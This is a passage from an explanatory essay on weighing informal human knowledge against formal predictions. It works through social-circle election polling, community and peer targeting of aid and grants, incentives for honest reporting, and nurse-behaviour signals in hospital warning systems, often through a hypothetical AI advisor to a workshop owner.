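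The argument for replacement is that a person has the best chance of believing what is true if she defers entirely to a better judge, because weighing the evidence again only lets her own errors back in. Goldberg's experts and the baseball enthusiasts, for example, would have done better if they had let the rule replace their reasons. The argument against replacement is that users often cannot follow an AI system's reasoning, as Lange also notes, and a user who can't see what went into an answer can't tell whether it has taken account of what she knows.

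The broken leg is a hard case for the replacement view. Taken literally, the view requires the sociologist to go on believing the 84% prediction while looking at the hip cast. A defender can reply that authority is limited to a particular domain and time, as in Lange's definition, so a prediction made before the accident has no authority after it. Or the defender can say that the output replaces only the reasons the system has already considered. The owner would then set aside the timber supplier's late payment if it is in the credit records, but would still consider the bailiffs. This makes the view much more plausible, and also brings it close to the total evidence view, on which she should not count the late payment twice either.

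The total evidence view is easy to apply to the cast, since the cast clearly outweighs the equation. It is harder to apply to the owner who thinks she has found a broken-leg exception when she has only heard a rumour. On this view, she should give the rumour its proper weight, but the clinical studies suggest that she will probably give it too much. She may form more accurate beliefs by deferring except in the most obvious cases than by trying to weigh everything, even if weighing everything is the correct standard.

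The advisor has no such reason to treat its first estimate as final because, unlike an actuarial table, it can revise its answer when given a new fact. The owner should therefore tell the advisor about the bailiffs before deciding whether to defer to it. If she has seen the changed locks herself and the advisor still puts the risk at 5%, she has good reason to think it is no authority on this supplier.

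## Voters asked how their friends will vote

In most of the clinical studies, one person judged one case at a time. Election polls can show how useful informal social knowledge is when thousands of people each contribute a little. Pollsters usually ask people how they intend to vote. With the social-circle question, they ask respondents how the people they know will vote, so the answers mix hearsay and impressions.

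In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (2018), Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked respondents to estimate what percentage of their social contacts would vote, and what percentage of those voters would choose each candidate. They defined social contacts as the adult friends, relatives, colleagues and other acquaintances a respondent had communicated with in the past month.

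To make a forecast, the researchers multiply each respondent's two percentages, average the products, and divide by the average turnout estimate. Suppose one respondent expects 80% of her contacts to vote and 60% of those voters to choose a certain candidate, while another expects 40% to vote and 30% of those voters to choose that candidate. The products are 48% and 12%, which average 30%. The average turnout estimate is 60%, so the forecast is 30/60, or 50%. Averaging the 60% and the 30% would give 45%, because it ignores the higher expected turnout among the first respondent's contacts. The researchers also give extra weight to respondents from groups that are scarce in the sample.

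### How accurate the forecasts were

Galesic and colleagues analysed answers that two American panels gave in the last days before the 2016 presidential election, with 1,822 respondents from the market research firm GfK and 2,229 from the University of Southern California (USC). In France, 1,003 people answered just before the first round of the 2017 presidential election. Everyone said how they would vote themselves as well as how they thought their friends would vote, so both forecasts came from the same people.

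People might find it harder to keep track of their friends' votes when there are many parties. Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties*, tested this with 13 parties in the Netherlands and eight in Sweden. Complexity Science Hub's *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025) adds a result from Austria. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the forecast and actual vote shares.

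| Election | Respondents | Error from own intentions | Error from social circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2016 (GfK) | 1,822 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| US 2016 (USC) | 2,229 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| France 2017, first round | 1,003 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| France 2017, second round | 1,003 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Netherlands 2017 | 2,230 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Sweden 2018 | 1,963 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Austria 2024 | 990 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

The social-circle forecast did better every time, though only slightly in the USC and Dutch polls. In the first French round, an average of 20 ordinary polls was more accurate than both forecasts, with an error of 0.8.

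In the American polls, respondents' answers about their friends predicted the gap between the two main candidates less accurately than their own voting intentions did. Clinton won the popular vote by 2.1 points. GfK's respondents put her ahead by 3.0 points when they gave their own intentions and by 6.5 when they described their friends. USC's respondents wrongly put Trump ahead, by 1.5 points on their own intentions and 3.9 on their friends'. Most of the improvement in the GfK poll came from the minor candidates, who won 5.7% of the vote. Respondents' own intentions put these candidates at 10.6%, compared with 6.1% for their answers about friends.

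A US presidential candidate needs a majority in the Electoral College, where nearly every state gives all its votes to the candidate who wins there. The forecast from USC's social-circle answers was the only one of the four to correctly predict this majority for Trump. But it also predicted that he would win the popular vote, which he lost, so it was right about the Electoral College partly by luck.

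In 2020, USC's poll of more than 4,000 people gave Biden a national lead of 9.3 points based on respondents' own voting intentions and 3.4 points based on how they expected their social circles to vote, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Election Polls Are More Accurate if They Ask Participants How Others Will Vote*. Biden's final lead was 4.5 points, so the social-circle answers were closer. State by state, however, those answers wrongly implied a narrow Trump victory in the Electoral College. A sample of 4,000 averages only about 80 people per state, too few to call a close state.

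The Complexity Science Hub reports that, in the 2024 US election, polls were again more accurate when they asked people how their social circles would vote than when they asked about people's own intentions. A related method, asking about neighbours, did less well that year. YouGov, a polling firm, used it in four swing states for a client who won tens of millions of dollars betting on the election. YouGov later found that the neighbour question predicted the right winner in all four states, but overstated Trump's support so much that every result fell outside the forecast's margin of error. Asking people about their own vote predicted the right winner in only two states, but all four results fell within that forecast's margin.

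### Why asking about friends might help

The most obvious explanation is that each respondent describes people the pollster never reached, which in effect enlarges the sample. In the GfK poll, the standard error of Clinton's share, which measures random sampling error, was 1.22 points when respondents were asked about their own intentions and 0.78 when they were asked about their social circles. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so asking about social circles reduced the error as much as interviewing about 2.4 times as many people would have (1.22/0.78, squared).

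Respondents' friends may also include the kinds of people who rarely answer polls. Olsson, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Combining survey questions with a Bayesian bootstrap method yields accurate election forecasts*, asked 5,351 people about the ages and education of their contacts. The contacts they described matched the population better than the respondents did, even after weighting. But a panel's friends can leave out the same kinds of people as the panel does. Denk, a new Dutch party, won 2.1% of the vote in 2017, and the questions about respondents' own votes and their friends' votes both gave it about 0.3%.

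A social circle is also a biased sample because sociable people belong to more circles. *Human social sensing is an untapped resource for computational social science* (Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of eight students who average 2.5 friends each, while their friends average 3.0. This skews a poll about friends' votes if sociable people favor one party. Suppose a country is evenly split, but one party's supporters average 12 contacts and the other's average 10. If people mix regardless of party, 12 of every 22 contacts will support the first party, and a poll that asks about contacts will show a nine-point lead where there is a tie.

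In *Polling by asking people about their neighbors* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggests this as one explanation for a failure of this method in the 2022 congressional elections. In a Marist College poll, respondents' own voting intentions were split about evenly between the parties, but their answers about family, friends and coworkers put the Republicans 12 points ahead among registered voters, which was far from the result. Gelman says another possible explanation is that Republicans were more open about their politics.

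Some people may find it less embarrassing to say that their friends support an unpopular candidate than to say that they do. If so, asking about friends should help most with controversial parties, but Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found no significant gain for the populist parties in the Netherlands or Sweden. In Sweden, people's own stated intentions put the populists at 19.0%, above the 17.5% they received, which is hard to explain if supporters were embarrassed to admit their choice. In USC's 2016 poll, own intentions put Trump at 46.3%, almost exactly the 46.1% he received. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of hidden voters in 2020, but that evidence is also secondhand, because it comes from asking people which of their contacts might be reluctant to reveal their views.

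Finally, friends influence each other, so a person's circle may show how she will vote before she knows it herself. Galesic and colleagues followed 1,263 people in the USC panel from August 2016 until after the election. By September, participants' reports about their friends had turned towards Trump, while their own intentions still favoured Clinton. Among people who stated the same intention in the final week, those whose circles were 10 points more favourable to Trump were about 1.5 points more likely to vote for him. Friends persuading each other could explain this, but so could people attributing to their friends a view they were starting to adopt themselves.

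Impressions of friends can also be out of date. The Dutch Labour Party won 5.7% in 2017, the largest defeat in the country's parliamentary history. Five weeks earlier, the estimate based on respondents' own voting intentions was 10.2%, and the estimate based on how they expected their social circles to vote was 14.0%. Perhaps respondents still thought of their friends as Labour voters after the friends had left the party.

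### How well people know their contacts

According to the 2021 review by Galesic and colleagues, people are fairly good at estimating how common something is among their contacts, but less accurate about a particular individual or a population they have no direct experience of. A user's statement that "most of the people I know are worried" is therefore probably more reliable than her statement that a particular friend or the whole country is worried.

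People also tend to assume that others agree with them. Carlson and Hill, in *How Accurate Are Beliefs About the Politics of Others?*, asked participants how likely it was that particular strangers had voted for Trump in 2016, and gradually revealed facts about each stranger, such as race, state and party. Their guesses were off by less than five points on average. Clinton voters' guesses were biased towards Clinton by 3.5 points, and Trump voters' towards Trump by 8.6. YouGov found a similar bias in what people said about their neighbourhoods.

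A warning may reduce this bias. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *On the Robustness of Social-Circle Surveys*, asked Americans whether Trump should have a second term and how many other participants would say yes. Those who said yes estimated 52% on average, and those who said no estimated 34%. In another group, who first read a short explanation of how we project our own views onto others, the estimates were 35% and 37% respectively. The two groups had only about 115 people each, and the question was about strangers, not friends. Still, an advisor could easily give a user the same warning before asking what her friends think.

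### One user with fifteen contacts

Suppose the workshop owner expects a tax on imported timber if a certain party wins the national election and asks her AI advisor whether to stock up. She supports the party and says 12 of the 15 people she has talked to will vote for it. The polls the advisor has read show a close race.

The owner would find about 12 supporters among her 15 contacts even in a close race. *Network topology effects on the social circle polls* (Palermo, Brugnoli and colleagues, 2025) estimates from the GfK and USC polls that about 24% of an average American voter's contacts preferred the other main candidate in 2016. If the owner's circle is similar, 11 or 12 of her 15 contacts would share her preference.

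In a representative panel this bias nearly cancels out, because the other party's supporters have like-minded friends too. Suppose the owner's party has 52% support and its rival 48%. In the model used by Palermo and colleagues, the party's supporters would say that 77% of their contacts agree with them, and the rival's supporters would say 75%. Averaging everyone's answers gives a lead of 3.5 points, close to the true lead of 4. According to LMU's *Big data are no substitute for personal input in surveys*, Frauke Kreuter, a co-author of the 2021 review, calls a controlled and representative sample of informants "the crucial prerequisite" for this kind of survey. An AI company that pooled what millions of users said about their friends would lack such a sample, because it would hear only from people who chose to use its chatbot and to mention the election.

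With one user, nothing cancels out. The formula for the effective number of independent reports shows how little her circle adds. If the country is evenly split and each contact agrees with her with probability h, the correlation between two contacts' votes is (2h − 1)². When h is 76%, the correlation is 0.27, and her 15 contacts are worth

15 / (1 + 14 × 0.27) = 3.1 randomly chosen voters.

If 90% of her contacts agree with her, the correlation is 0.64 and they are worth 1.5 voters. Even a thousand such contacts would be worth only about 1.6. In Ahlstrom-Vij's simulations, giving everyone more contacts also hardly made the survey more accurate when 90% of people's contacts were like-minded. The calculation of what her contacts are worth assumes that they resemble each other only because they resemble her. If they also talk to each other, the correlation is higher and they are worth even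 less.

The advisor can also work out the likelihood ratio directly, because it knows which party she supports. In Palermo and colleagues' model, she is only 1.05 times as likely to find 12 supporters among her 15 contacts if the party has 52% support nationally as if it has 48%. If all 15 supported the party, the ratio would be 1.33, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 57%. A perfectly random poll of 1,000 people that found 520 supporters would have a ratio of about 25. The advisor should therefore leave its forecast almost unchanged.

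The advisor should be equally cautious if she says everyone expects the party to win, because those expectations may come from news the advisor has already read. Olsson and colleagues allow for this when they combine people's own intentions, their reports about friends and their predictions for their state. They estimate how much of the predictions rests on information everybody shares, and count that part once instead of once per respondent. Their 2020 forecast gave reports about friends 59% of the weight, predictions 27% and own intentions 13%. Still, in 2024 people's estimates of the overall vote were slightly more accurate than their reports about friends in both the US and Austria, according to the Complexity Science Hub.

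Her contacts can tell her much more about what people nearby will do. Suppose there are 20 other workshops in her town, her 15 contacts each run one, and 12 say they will stock up on timber before the election. If they all do as they say, between 12 and 17 of the 20 workshops will stock up, depending on the five owners she hasn't asked. It doesn't matter here that her contacts are like-minded, because she has asked most of the people concerned. No national poll covers this, so the advisor should adopt her estimate and warn her that the local timber yard may run short, whichever party wins.

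## Villagers asked to rank their neighbours for aid and grants

People asked which of their neighbours should receive money can often gain by giving misleading answers, whereas the other workshop owners had no such incentive when they told the owner about their timber orders. Aid programmes have therefore tested both what neighbours know and how honestly they report it.

A government cannot look up poor people's incomes where most of them work without payslips. Many governments use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's spending from things an official can check, such as its roof, its motorbike and the number of children. Others ask the neighbours, who may know of a broken-leg cue, a relevant fact that the formula leaves out. For example, if a family with a large house has just lost its earner to illness, the formula may still class it as comfortable, but the people next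 door would know about the loss.

### Three ways to choose in 640 Indonesian villages

For *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the Indonesian government to compare the two approaches and a mixture of them. They chose one neighbourhood, with 54 households on average, in each of 640 villages and randomly assigned each neighbourhood one of the three methods. About 30% of households would receive a single payment of $3, slightly more than a labourer's daily wage.

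Under the asset score, officials went door to door recording 49 facts about each household, then used a formula to pick the poorest. Under the community method, residents met and ranked households along a string, with the richest at one end and the poorest at the other. A facilitator held up cards with the households' names one at a time, and the residents agreed where each belonged. Under the mixed method, residents ranked households the same way, then officials surveyed those near the bottom and used the formula to make the final choice among them.

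An independent survey firm had already measured what a sample of households spent. A method made an error if it left out a household below the poverty line, about $2 per person per day at local prices, or paid one above it. The score misclassified about 30% of households and the other two methods about 33%, a difference that was only weakly significant. Most of the extra errors involved households near the line. Among the very poorest, the score missed 48%, and the residents missed about the same share. In simulations with larger payments, the choice of method made no significant difference to poverty.

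Residents were much happier with their own lists than with those based on the score. Comment boxes collected an average of 1.7 complaints per neighbourhood under the score and 0.6 under the community method. Among neighbourhood heads, 57% thought the score was an appropriate method, compared with 94% for the community method.

### Did the villagers make mistakes?

To test whether local leaders had steered the money to their relatives, Alatas and colleagues invited only leaders to a randomly chosen half of the meetings. The error rate didn't change. Leaders and their relatives were about seven percentage points less likely to be paid under the community method than under the score.

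Tiredness may have made the residents' rankings less accurate. The meetings took an average of an hour and 40 minutes, and the facilitators showed the cards in random order. Residents did slightly better than the score at the start and worse by the end, although the evidence for this decline is weak. An advisor that has to ask about thirty suppliers should probably start with the most important ones.

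The best-supported explanation is that residents judged poverty by something other than spending. The facilitator had asked them which household was better off, not which spent less. The table shows how strongly each method's final ranking correlated with three other rankings of the same households.

| Compared with | Asset score | Community method |
|---|---|---|
| Measured spending per person | 0.45 | 0.39 |
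| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The last row is better evidence than the private rankings, which could share the meeting's mistakes. It shows that the community's choices agreed more closely than the formula's did with how poor people felt themselves to be. Neighbours ranked widows' households about ten percentage points poorer than others with the same spending. They ranked the relatives of local leaders as richer, perhaps because such families can get help in a bad month. The private rankings also helped predict spending after Alatas and colleagues had allowed for everything in the score, so the neighbours knew things the formula left out. The researchers could not rule out that residents lacked some of the formula's information, but concluded that this was not the main reason for the difference.

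A government that only wants to reach the households with the lowest spending should therefore use the score, though it would gain little. If it wants to help those in most hardship, it also needs to know how residents view hardship. The workshop owner's advisor faces a similar ambiguity when a friend says that her supplier is "in trouble". The friend may mean late deliveries or a family quarrel, and the advisor can't tell what the report is evidence of until it knows which.

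The mixed method was as inaccurate as the meeting and pleased people less. Alatas and colleagues suggest that it might work better to reverse the order, using the score to choose households first and then letting residents add very poor ones that it had missed. Neighbours would then mainly identify exceptional cases that the score doesn't capture.

The main results have held up in larger programmes. *Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) covers a national expansion of community targeting in Indonesia and an experiment in which villages decided who would receive a much more valuable benefit. In both, villages favoured poorer households almost as strongly as a fully up-to-date score would have, and gave extra weight to widowhood and recent illness.

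### Neighbours against phone records

Community knowledge did much worse in Bangladesh. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) made the first direct comparison of an asset score, community meetings and machine learning from mobile phone records. They surveyed the spending of 5,006 households in 180 neighbourhoods of Cox's Bazar district. Their machine learning model used 1,578 statistics about each phone subscriber, such as how often the person called, topped up credit or moved between phone masts. At the meetings, 12 to 25 residents picked the poorest fifth of their neighbourhood, who each received about $9.

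The researchers also asked people in private to rate themselves and eight neighbours, with no money at stake. The table gives each method's correlation with measured spending and the share of the poorest 21% of households it found.

| Method | Correlation with spending | Share of poorest found |
|---|---|---|
| Asset score | 0.65 | 52% |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.40 | 30% |
| Phone records | 0.23 | 32% |
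| Neighbours' private ratings | 0.23 | 28% |
| Community meeting | 0.15 | 26% |
| Random choice | 0.00 | 21% |

The meetings did only slightly better than chance. They favoured widows and widowers, as in Indonesia, but a different idea of poverty doesn't explain the result this time, because their choices matched households' own sense of their wealth only slightly better than they matched spending. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the residents, because the facts for the score came from the same March 2023 interviews as the spending figures, while the meetings took place eight months later, in November. Aiken and colleagues cite an estimate that an asset score loses about nine percentage points of accuracy for each year its data age, so the delay could explain some of the gap, but surely not most of it.

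When the researchers counted only ratings from neighbours who were confident that they knew the household, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.32. An advisor can similarly ask a user how well she, or her informant, knows the supplier.

Adding the meetings' rankings to the score did not make it more accurate, and simple arithmetic shows why. Even if the rankings were unrelated to the score, so that everything in them was new, the best weighted sum of the two would have a correlation with spending of about

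√(0.65² + 0.15²) = 0.67,

against 0.65 for the score alone. A weak source can add little to a strong one on average, although it may still catch an occasional broken leg. Two moderately good sources can gain more from each other. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, describes a study of an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan that measured how often each method would rank a randomly chosen eligible household as poorer than an ineligible one. Phone records did so 68% of the time and an asset index 73%, while phone records and survey data together reached 78%.

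People in Bangladesh were nevertheless 27 percentage points more likely to be satisfied with the meetings than with the phone method, although households received $300 each under the phone method. But the researchers had told people almost nothing about how the phone method worked, and had not assigned the methods at random.

### Entrepreneurs who rank one another

Predicting who would make good use of money is harder than saying who is poor. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, tested whether small traders in India could predict this about their peers. The 1,345 participants were tailors, grocers, food sellers and similar traders in the city of Amravati. None had a permanent paid employee or more than $1,000 in business capital. The researchers put them into groups of about five near neighbours, who typically saw each other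 most days.

Each person went behind a screen and ranked the group by how much a $100 grant would raise each member's monthly profit. A video stressed that they should rank by the increase in profit, not its current level, since a trader with high profits may have no use for more capital. The researchers then gave grants to a third of the participants by lottery, so they could compare winners' and losers' profits among the highly ranked, and again among the rest. The lottery avoided the missing outcomes that weakened the parole studies.

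On average, the grant raised profits by 9.4% of its value each month, or about $9. For people whose peers had ranked them in the top third, estimates of this gain ranged from 24% to 30%. Hussam and colleagues calculate that giving the grants to these people would have roughly tripled the total return.

The rankings also added to what a questionnaire could show. Among people with similar recorded characteristics, such as education, age, type of business and past profits, those in the top third of the rankings gained 18 to 36 percentage points more per month than those in the bottom third. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings but found a coding error in a table that compared the two kinds of information. In the corrected table, the grant raised monthly profits by 25.8% of its value for the third of traders who looked best on recorded characteristics,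 and by 24.2% for the third their peers ranked highest. The gap was wider for household income, so recorded characteristics are the better guide if only one kind of information is available. But for the top third on both kinds together, monthly profits rose by 37.8% of the grant's value. Unlike in Bangladesh, the rankings added enough to the recorded characteristics to make combining them worthwhile.

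One weakness is that the traders reported their own profits. Someone who boasts to surveyors probably boasts to neighbours too, so neighbours who repeat the boast would seem well informed. Comparing lottery winners with losers removes the problem if boasters exaggerate by a fixed amount, because both groups do so equally. The problem remains if they exaggerate in proportion to their profits, though the comparison of people with similar profits makes this explanation less likely.

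### When the ranking decides who gets the money

Those rankings of expected returns were only for research. For other questions, about income, profits and assets, Hussam and colleagues told a random half of the groups that whoever ranked top would receive extra lottery tickets for the grant. In those groups, the correlation between the rankings and the truth was 30% to 34% lower. People moved themselves, relatives and close friends up the list. The researchers identified close friends by asking the other group members who was close to whom, so nobody could hide a friendship by not mentioning it.

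The researchers tried two remedies. One was to make people show their rankings to the rest of the group. This made reports about others more accurate when no grant was at stake, but had no effect when one was. Perhaps people are reluctant to rank a friend low while the friend is watching. Hussam and colleagues also say the difference may be noise.

The other remedy was to pay for honest answers using a rule called the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which doesn't require checking anyone's answer against the facts. Suppose Asha predicts that 60% of the group will name the tailor as the most profitable trader. If Ravi names the tailor, the rule raises Asha's figure to, say, 70%. If he doesn't, it lowers the figure to 50%. Ravi's pay depends on how well the adjusted figure, y, predicts the answer of a third member, Meena. His score is 2y − y² if she names the tailor and 1 − y² if she doesn't.

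If Ravi believes in the tailor, he has evidence that Asha lacked when she said 60%, so he should think Meena is more than 60% likely to agree. If he puts the chance at 70%, he can expect a score of 0.79 for naming the tailor and 0.75 for not naming the tailor. If he doubts the tailor and puts the chance at 45%, he can expect 0.69 for naming the tailor and 0.75 for answering honestly. He therefore does best by being honest, provided that he expects the others to be honest and that the payment outweighs what he could gain by helping a friend.

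The researchers told participants in a video, without showing them this formula, that people who said what they truly believed would earn about 100 rupees more on average, two thirds of a day's wage. The payments made reports about other people substantially more accurate and reduced favouritism towards family and friends, but had little effect on what people said about themselves. The researchers never used the rankings of expected returns to decide who got a grant, so nobody knows how much of the 24% to 30% would remain if they did.

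It is not clear why favouritism did so much damage in Amravati and so little in Indonesia. The small size of the Indonesian payment, $3, may not be the reason, because Sumarto and colleagues found similar results with a far more valuable benefit. A meeting of half the neighbourhood may restrain people more than four onlookers do. Alatas and colleagues also tested whether leaders' families gained, which might miss the kind of favouritism seen in Amravati, where people favoured their own friends and relatives rather than any one family.

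### Telling ignorance from a motive

In Bangladesh, neighbours' ratings were inaccurate even in private and with no money at stake, so the main problem was probably that they lacked the information. In Amravati, people knew a good deal but reported less of it when they could gain by distorting the truth. Both problems make a report less reliable, but they affect its likelihood ratio differently.

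Suppose a sales representative visits the workshop owner's timber supplier every week. If he were honest, he would call 80% of failing suppliers shaky and 10% of sound ones, so a failing supplier would be 8 times as likely to be called shaky. But he works for a rival supplier, and half the time he calls a competitor shaky regardless of what he knows. He therefore calls 90% of failing suppliers shaky and 55% of sound ones, which lowers the ratio to 1.6. If the supplier's risk of failure was 5% before his warning, the warning raises it to only 8%.

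If he says instead that the supplier is sound, his motive doesn't affect how much his answer should change the estimate. An honest representative would call 20% of failing suppliers and 90% of sound ones sound. This one does so half as often in both cases, so the ratio is still about 0.22, and the risk falls to 1.2%. A motive makes an answer weaker evidence only when the answer serves that motive. If someone knows nothing about the supplier and calls 30% of firms shaky whether or not they are failing, the ratio is 1 for either answer.

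The advisor can therefore suggest that the owner ask the representative about firms that he doesn't compete with and whose condition she already knows. If he is right about those firms but has often been wrong about his rivals, he is informed but has a motive to mislead her about them, whereas if he is wrong about both, he doesn't know. She could also ask how the supplier is doing before she mentions that she is choosing between the two firms. The researchers in Amravati likewise collected the rankings of expected returns before they mentioned that any ranking could affect the grants.

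It also helps to ask who else would know and what they stand to gain. A haulier who wants to keep the supplier's business has a reason to speak well of it, so his warning deserves more weight than the representative's. How he handles his own money is even better evidence. If he now demands cash before loading, he is acting on his belief at some risk to himself.

The owner may have a motive too, for instance if she has already promised the contract to a cousin. Asking her whether she is biased probably won't help much, since payment and publicity did little to improve what the traders in Amravati said about themselves. The advisor would do better to ask for something that it or someone else can check, such as the date of a missed delivery or a copy of the supplier's demand for advance payment.

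## Nurses' worry as a signal in hospital warning systems

Hospitals can learn what nurses believe about patients from what the nurses do, without asking them. A nurse may notice that a patient looks paler or seems slightly confused well before vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure become alarming. On paper charts, nurses could flag a worry by circling a value in red or putting a coloured sheet at the front. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) explain in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* that electronic records have nothing that stands out in the same way, and that other staff rarely look at the comments nurses enter.

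### How CONCERN infers worry

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) is early warning software that estimates which patients are about to get dangerously worse. It infers nurses' worry from when and how often they check a patient and write notes, rather than asking for their opinion. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti et al., 2025) gives two examples. A nurse may take a patient's vital signs every two hours when the unit's policy requires it only every six. A nurse may also hold back a dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is about 60 when it is usually about 90.

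Every hour, the software analyses the past 24 hours of each patient's record and estimates the risk of deterioration in the next 24. It shows the result as a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in, and clicking the icon shows the factors behind the score. The developers built the model from 217,166 hospital stays between 2015 and 2019, looking for patterns that came before events such as death, cardiac arrest, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or a transfer to intensive care. These outcomes determined how much each pattern counted, so nobody had to decide in advance how far to trust the nurses.

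Other hospitals ask staff directly. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* describes a "Watcher" flag that clinicians set by hand and a concern score that they enter from 0 (none) to 3 (significant). Such a score works only if staff remember to fill it in. The researchers had two years of data on the flag but could use only the last six months of the concern score, because too few staff entered it before then. CONCERN gives nurses no extra form, but its signal is more ambiguous, since a nurse may be checking a patient every two hours because she is worried or because a doctor told her to.

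### The trial in four hospitals

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of CONCERN in two health systems in the north-eastern United States. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025. The researchers randomly assigned whole hospital units rather than individual patients. Staff in 37 units saw the scores, and another 37 units continued with usual care. Each health system took part for a year, between October 2020 and October 2022. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital encounters and excluded patients in palliative care or with orders not to resuscitate.

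| First event during the stay | CONCERN (33,024 encounters) | Usual care (27,869 encounters) | Adjusted change in risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower | 22% to 47% lower |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower | 1% to 14% lower |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher | 9% to 43% higher |

The researchers also report that stays were 11.2% shorter, although their adjusted ratio of 0.914 corresponds to a reduction of 8.6%. They found no significant difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions within 30 days.

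The fall in deaths is very large for a coloured icon that doesn't interrupt anyone. By chance, the usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had 9, which would tend to raise deaths under usual care. The analysis adjusted for this, and without the adjustment the fall would look even larger, at about 42%.

### Why more patients went to intensive care

Whether a patient is transferred to intensive care depends on staff decisions as well as on how ill the patient is. The increase in transfers could mean that more patients became dangerously ill, but that doesn't fit well with fewer deaths and less sepsis. It could also mean that false alarms led staff to transfer patients who didn't need intensive care, or that staff acted sooner on real warnings, which is how Rossetti and colleagues interpret it.

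A follow-up study weakly supports their reading. According to Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, it covered 54 patients who later developed sepsis and whose score had changed before an unanticipated transfer. Patients who moved to intensive care sooner after the change were less likely to die, and all those who moved more than 36 hours after the change died. But the delays were not randomly assigned, and the patients who waited longest may have had illnesses that were harder to recognise or treat.

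The trial also recorded only the first event in each stay, so a patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. Moving dying patients sooner would reduce the recorded deaths even if it saved nobody. Going by the adjusted ratios, the CONCERN group had about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers than it would have had under usual care. The counting rule could explain the whole fall in deaths only if nearly all of those extra patients died after their transfer, which seems unlikely. In another follow-up on Columbia's page, covering 1,013 stays with an unanticipated transfer, patients from CONCERN units died less often than those from usual-care units. That is reassuring, although sending patients to intensive care when they were less sick would also lower the death rate among those transferred.

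Even a useful transfer to intensive care requires a free bed there. Liu, who reviewed the trial enthusiastically for JournalFeed, advises hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting such a system.

### What the nurses' signal adds to vital signs

The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' signal. Staff in the CONCERN units also received training, posters, pocket cards and a new display that drew everyone's attention to the same patients. A red icon based on vital signs alone might have saved some of the same lives. To test this, researchers would need a third group of units with the same display and training but a score that left out nurses' behaviour. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, notes that a warning system's effect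 may depend on the whole process from measurement to treatment, not just the algorithm's accuracy.

Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, tested how much the signal contributes to prediction. They used the records of 63,285 intensive care patients from a database covering 208 American hospitals. For each patient, they tried to predict death, cardiac arrest or discharge from 24 hours of records ending 12 hours before the event. One model used a standard score based on vital signs and alertness. Another used only how often nurses had recorded each kind of observation, without the values. A third used both.

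| Model | Deteriorating patients it flagged | Flagged patients who deteriorated | F-measure | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 24% | 12% | 0.16 | 67% |
| Frequency of nurses' observations | 23% | 19% | 0.19 | 67% |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.25 | 71% |

The F-measure combines the first two columns and is high only when both are high. The last column shows how often a model rated a patient who deteriorated as higher-risk than one who didn't. Models that used only how often nurses had written something down did about as well as models that used only vital signs, and models that used both did better than either.

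However, the comparison was tilted towards the combined model, because its weights were fitted to data while the vital-signs score used fixed points and a fixed cut-off. Some of the combined model's advantage may come from weighing the same vital signs better. Both models that used nurses' observations had fitted weights, so it is safer to conclude that vital signs add to the nurses' signal than that the nurses' signal adds to vital signs. A fourth model, fitted to vital signs alone, would have shown whether it does. The study also used a simpler model than CONCERN, because the database didn't record the time of day. It didn't test whether the nurses' signal gives earlier warning, which the developers consider one of its main strengths.

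### Patients who look the same to the algorithm

A doctor can make more mistakes than an algorithm and still have useful information it lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this. Consider pairs of patients who are identical in every fact the algorithm uses, where a doctor hospitalised one and sent the other home, and only one turned out to need hospital care. If doctors relied only on those facts and chance, they would have hospitalised the right patient in about half of the pairs. If they chose correctly much more often than that, they must have used other information.

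The test checks whether the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes are independent once the algorithm's inputs are known. The researchers pair up many patients with identical inputs, then toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two decisions. They repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled decisions contain as few mistakes as the real ones. If that almost never happens, the doctors had information beyond those inputs.

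Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score rates such patients from 0 to 23 using nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and liver disease. The researchers counted a patient as needing hospital care if she required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% met this definition.

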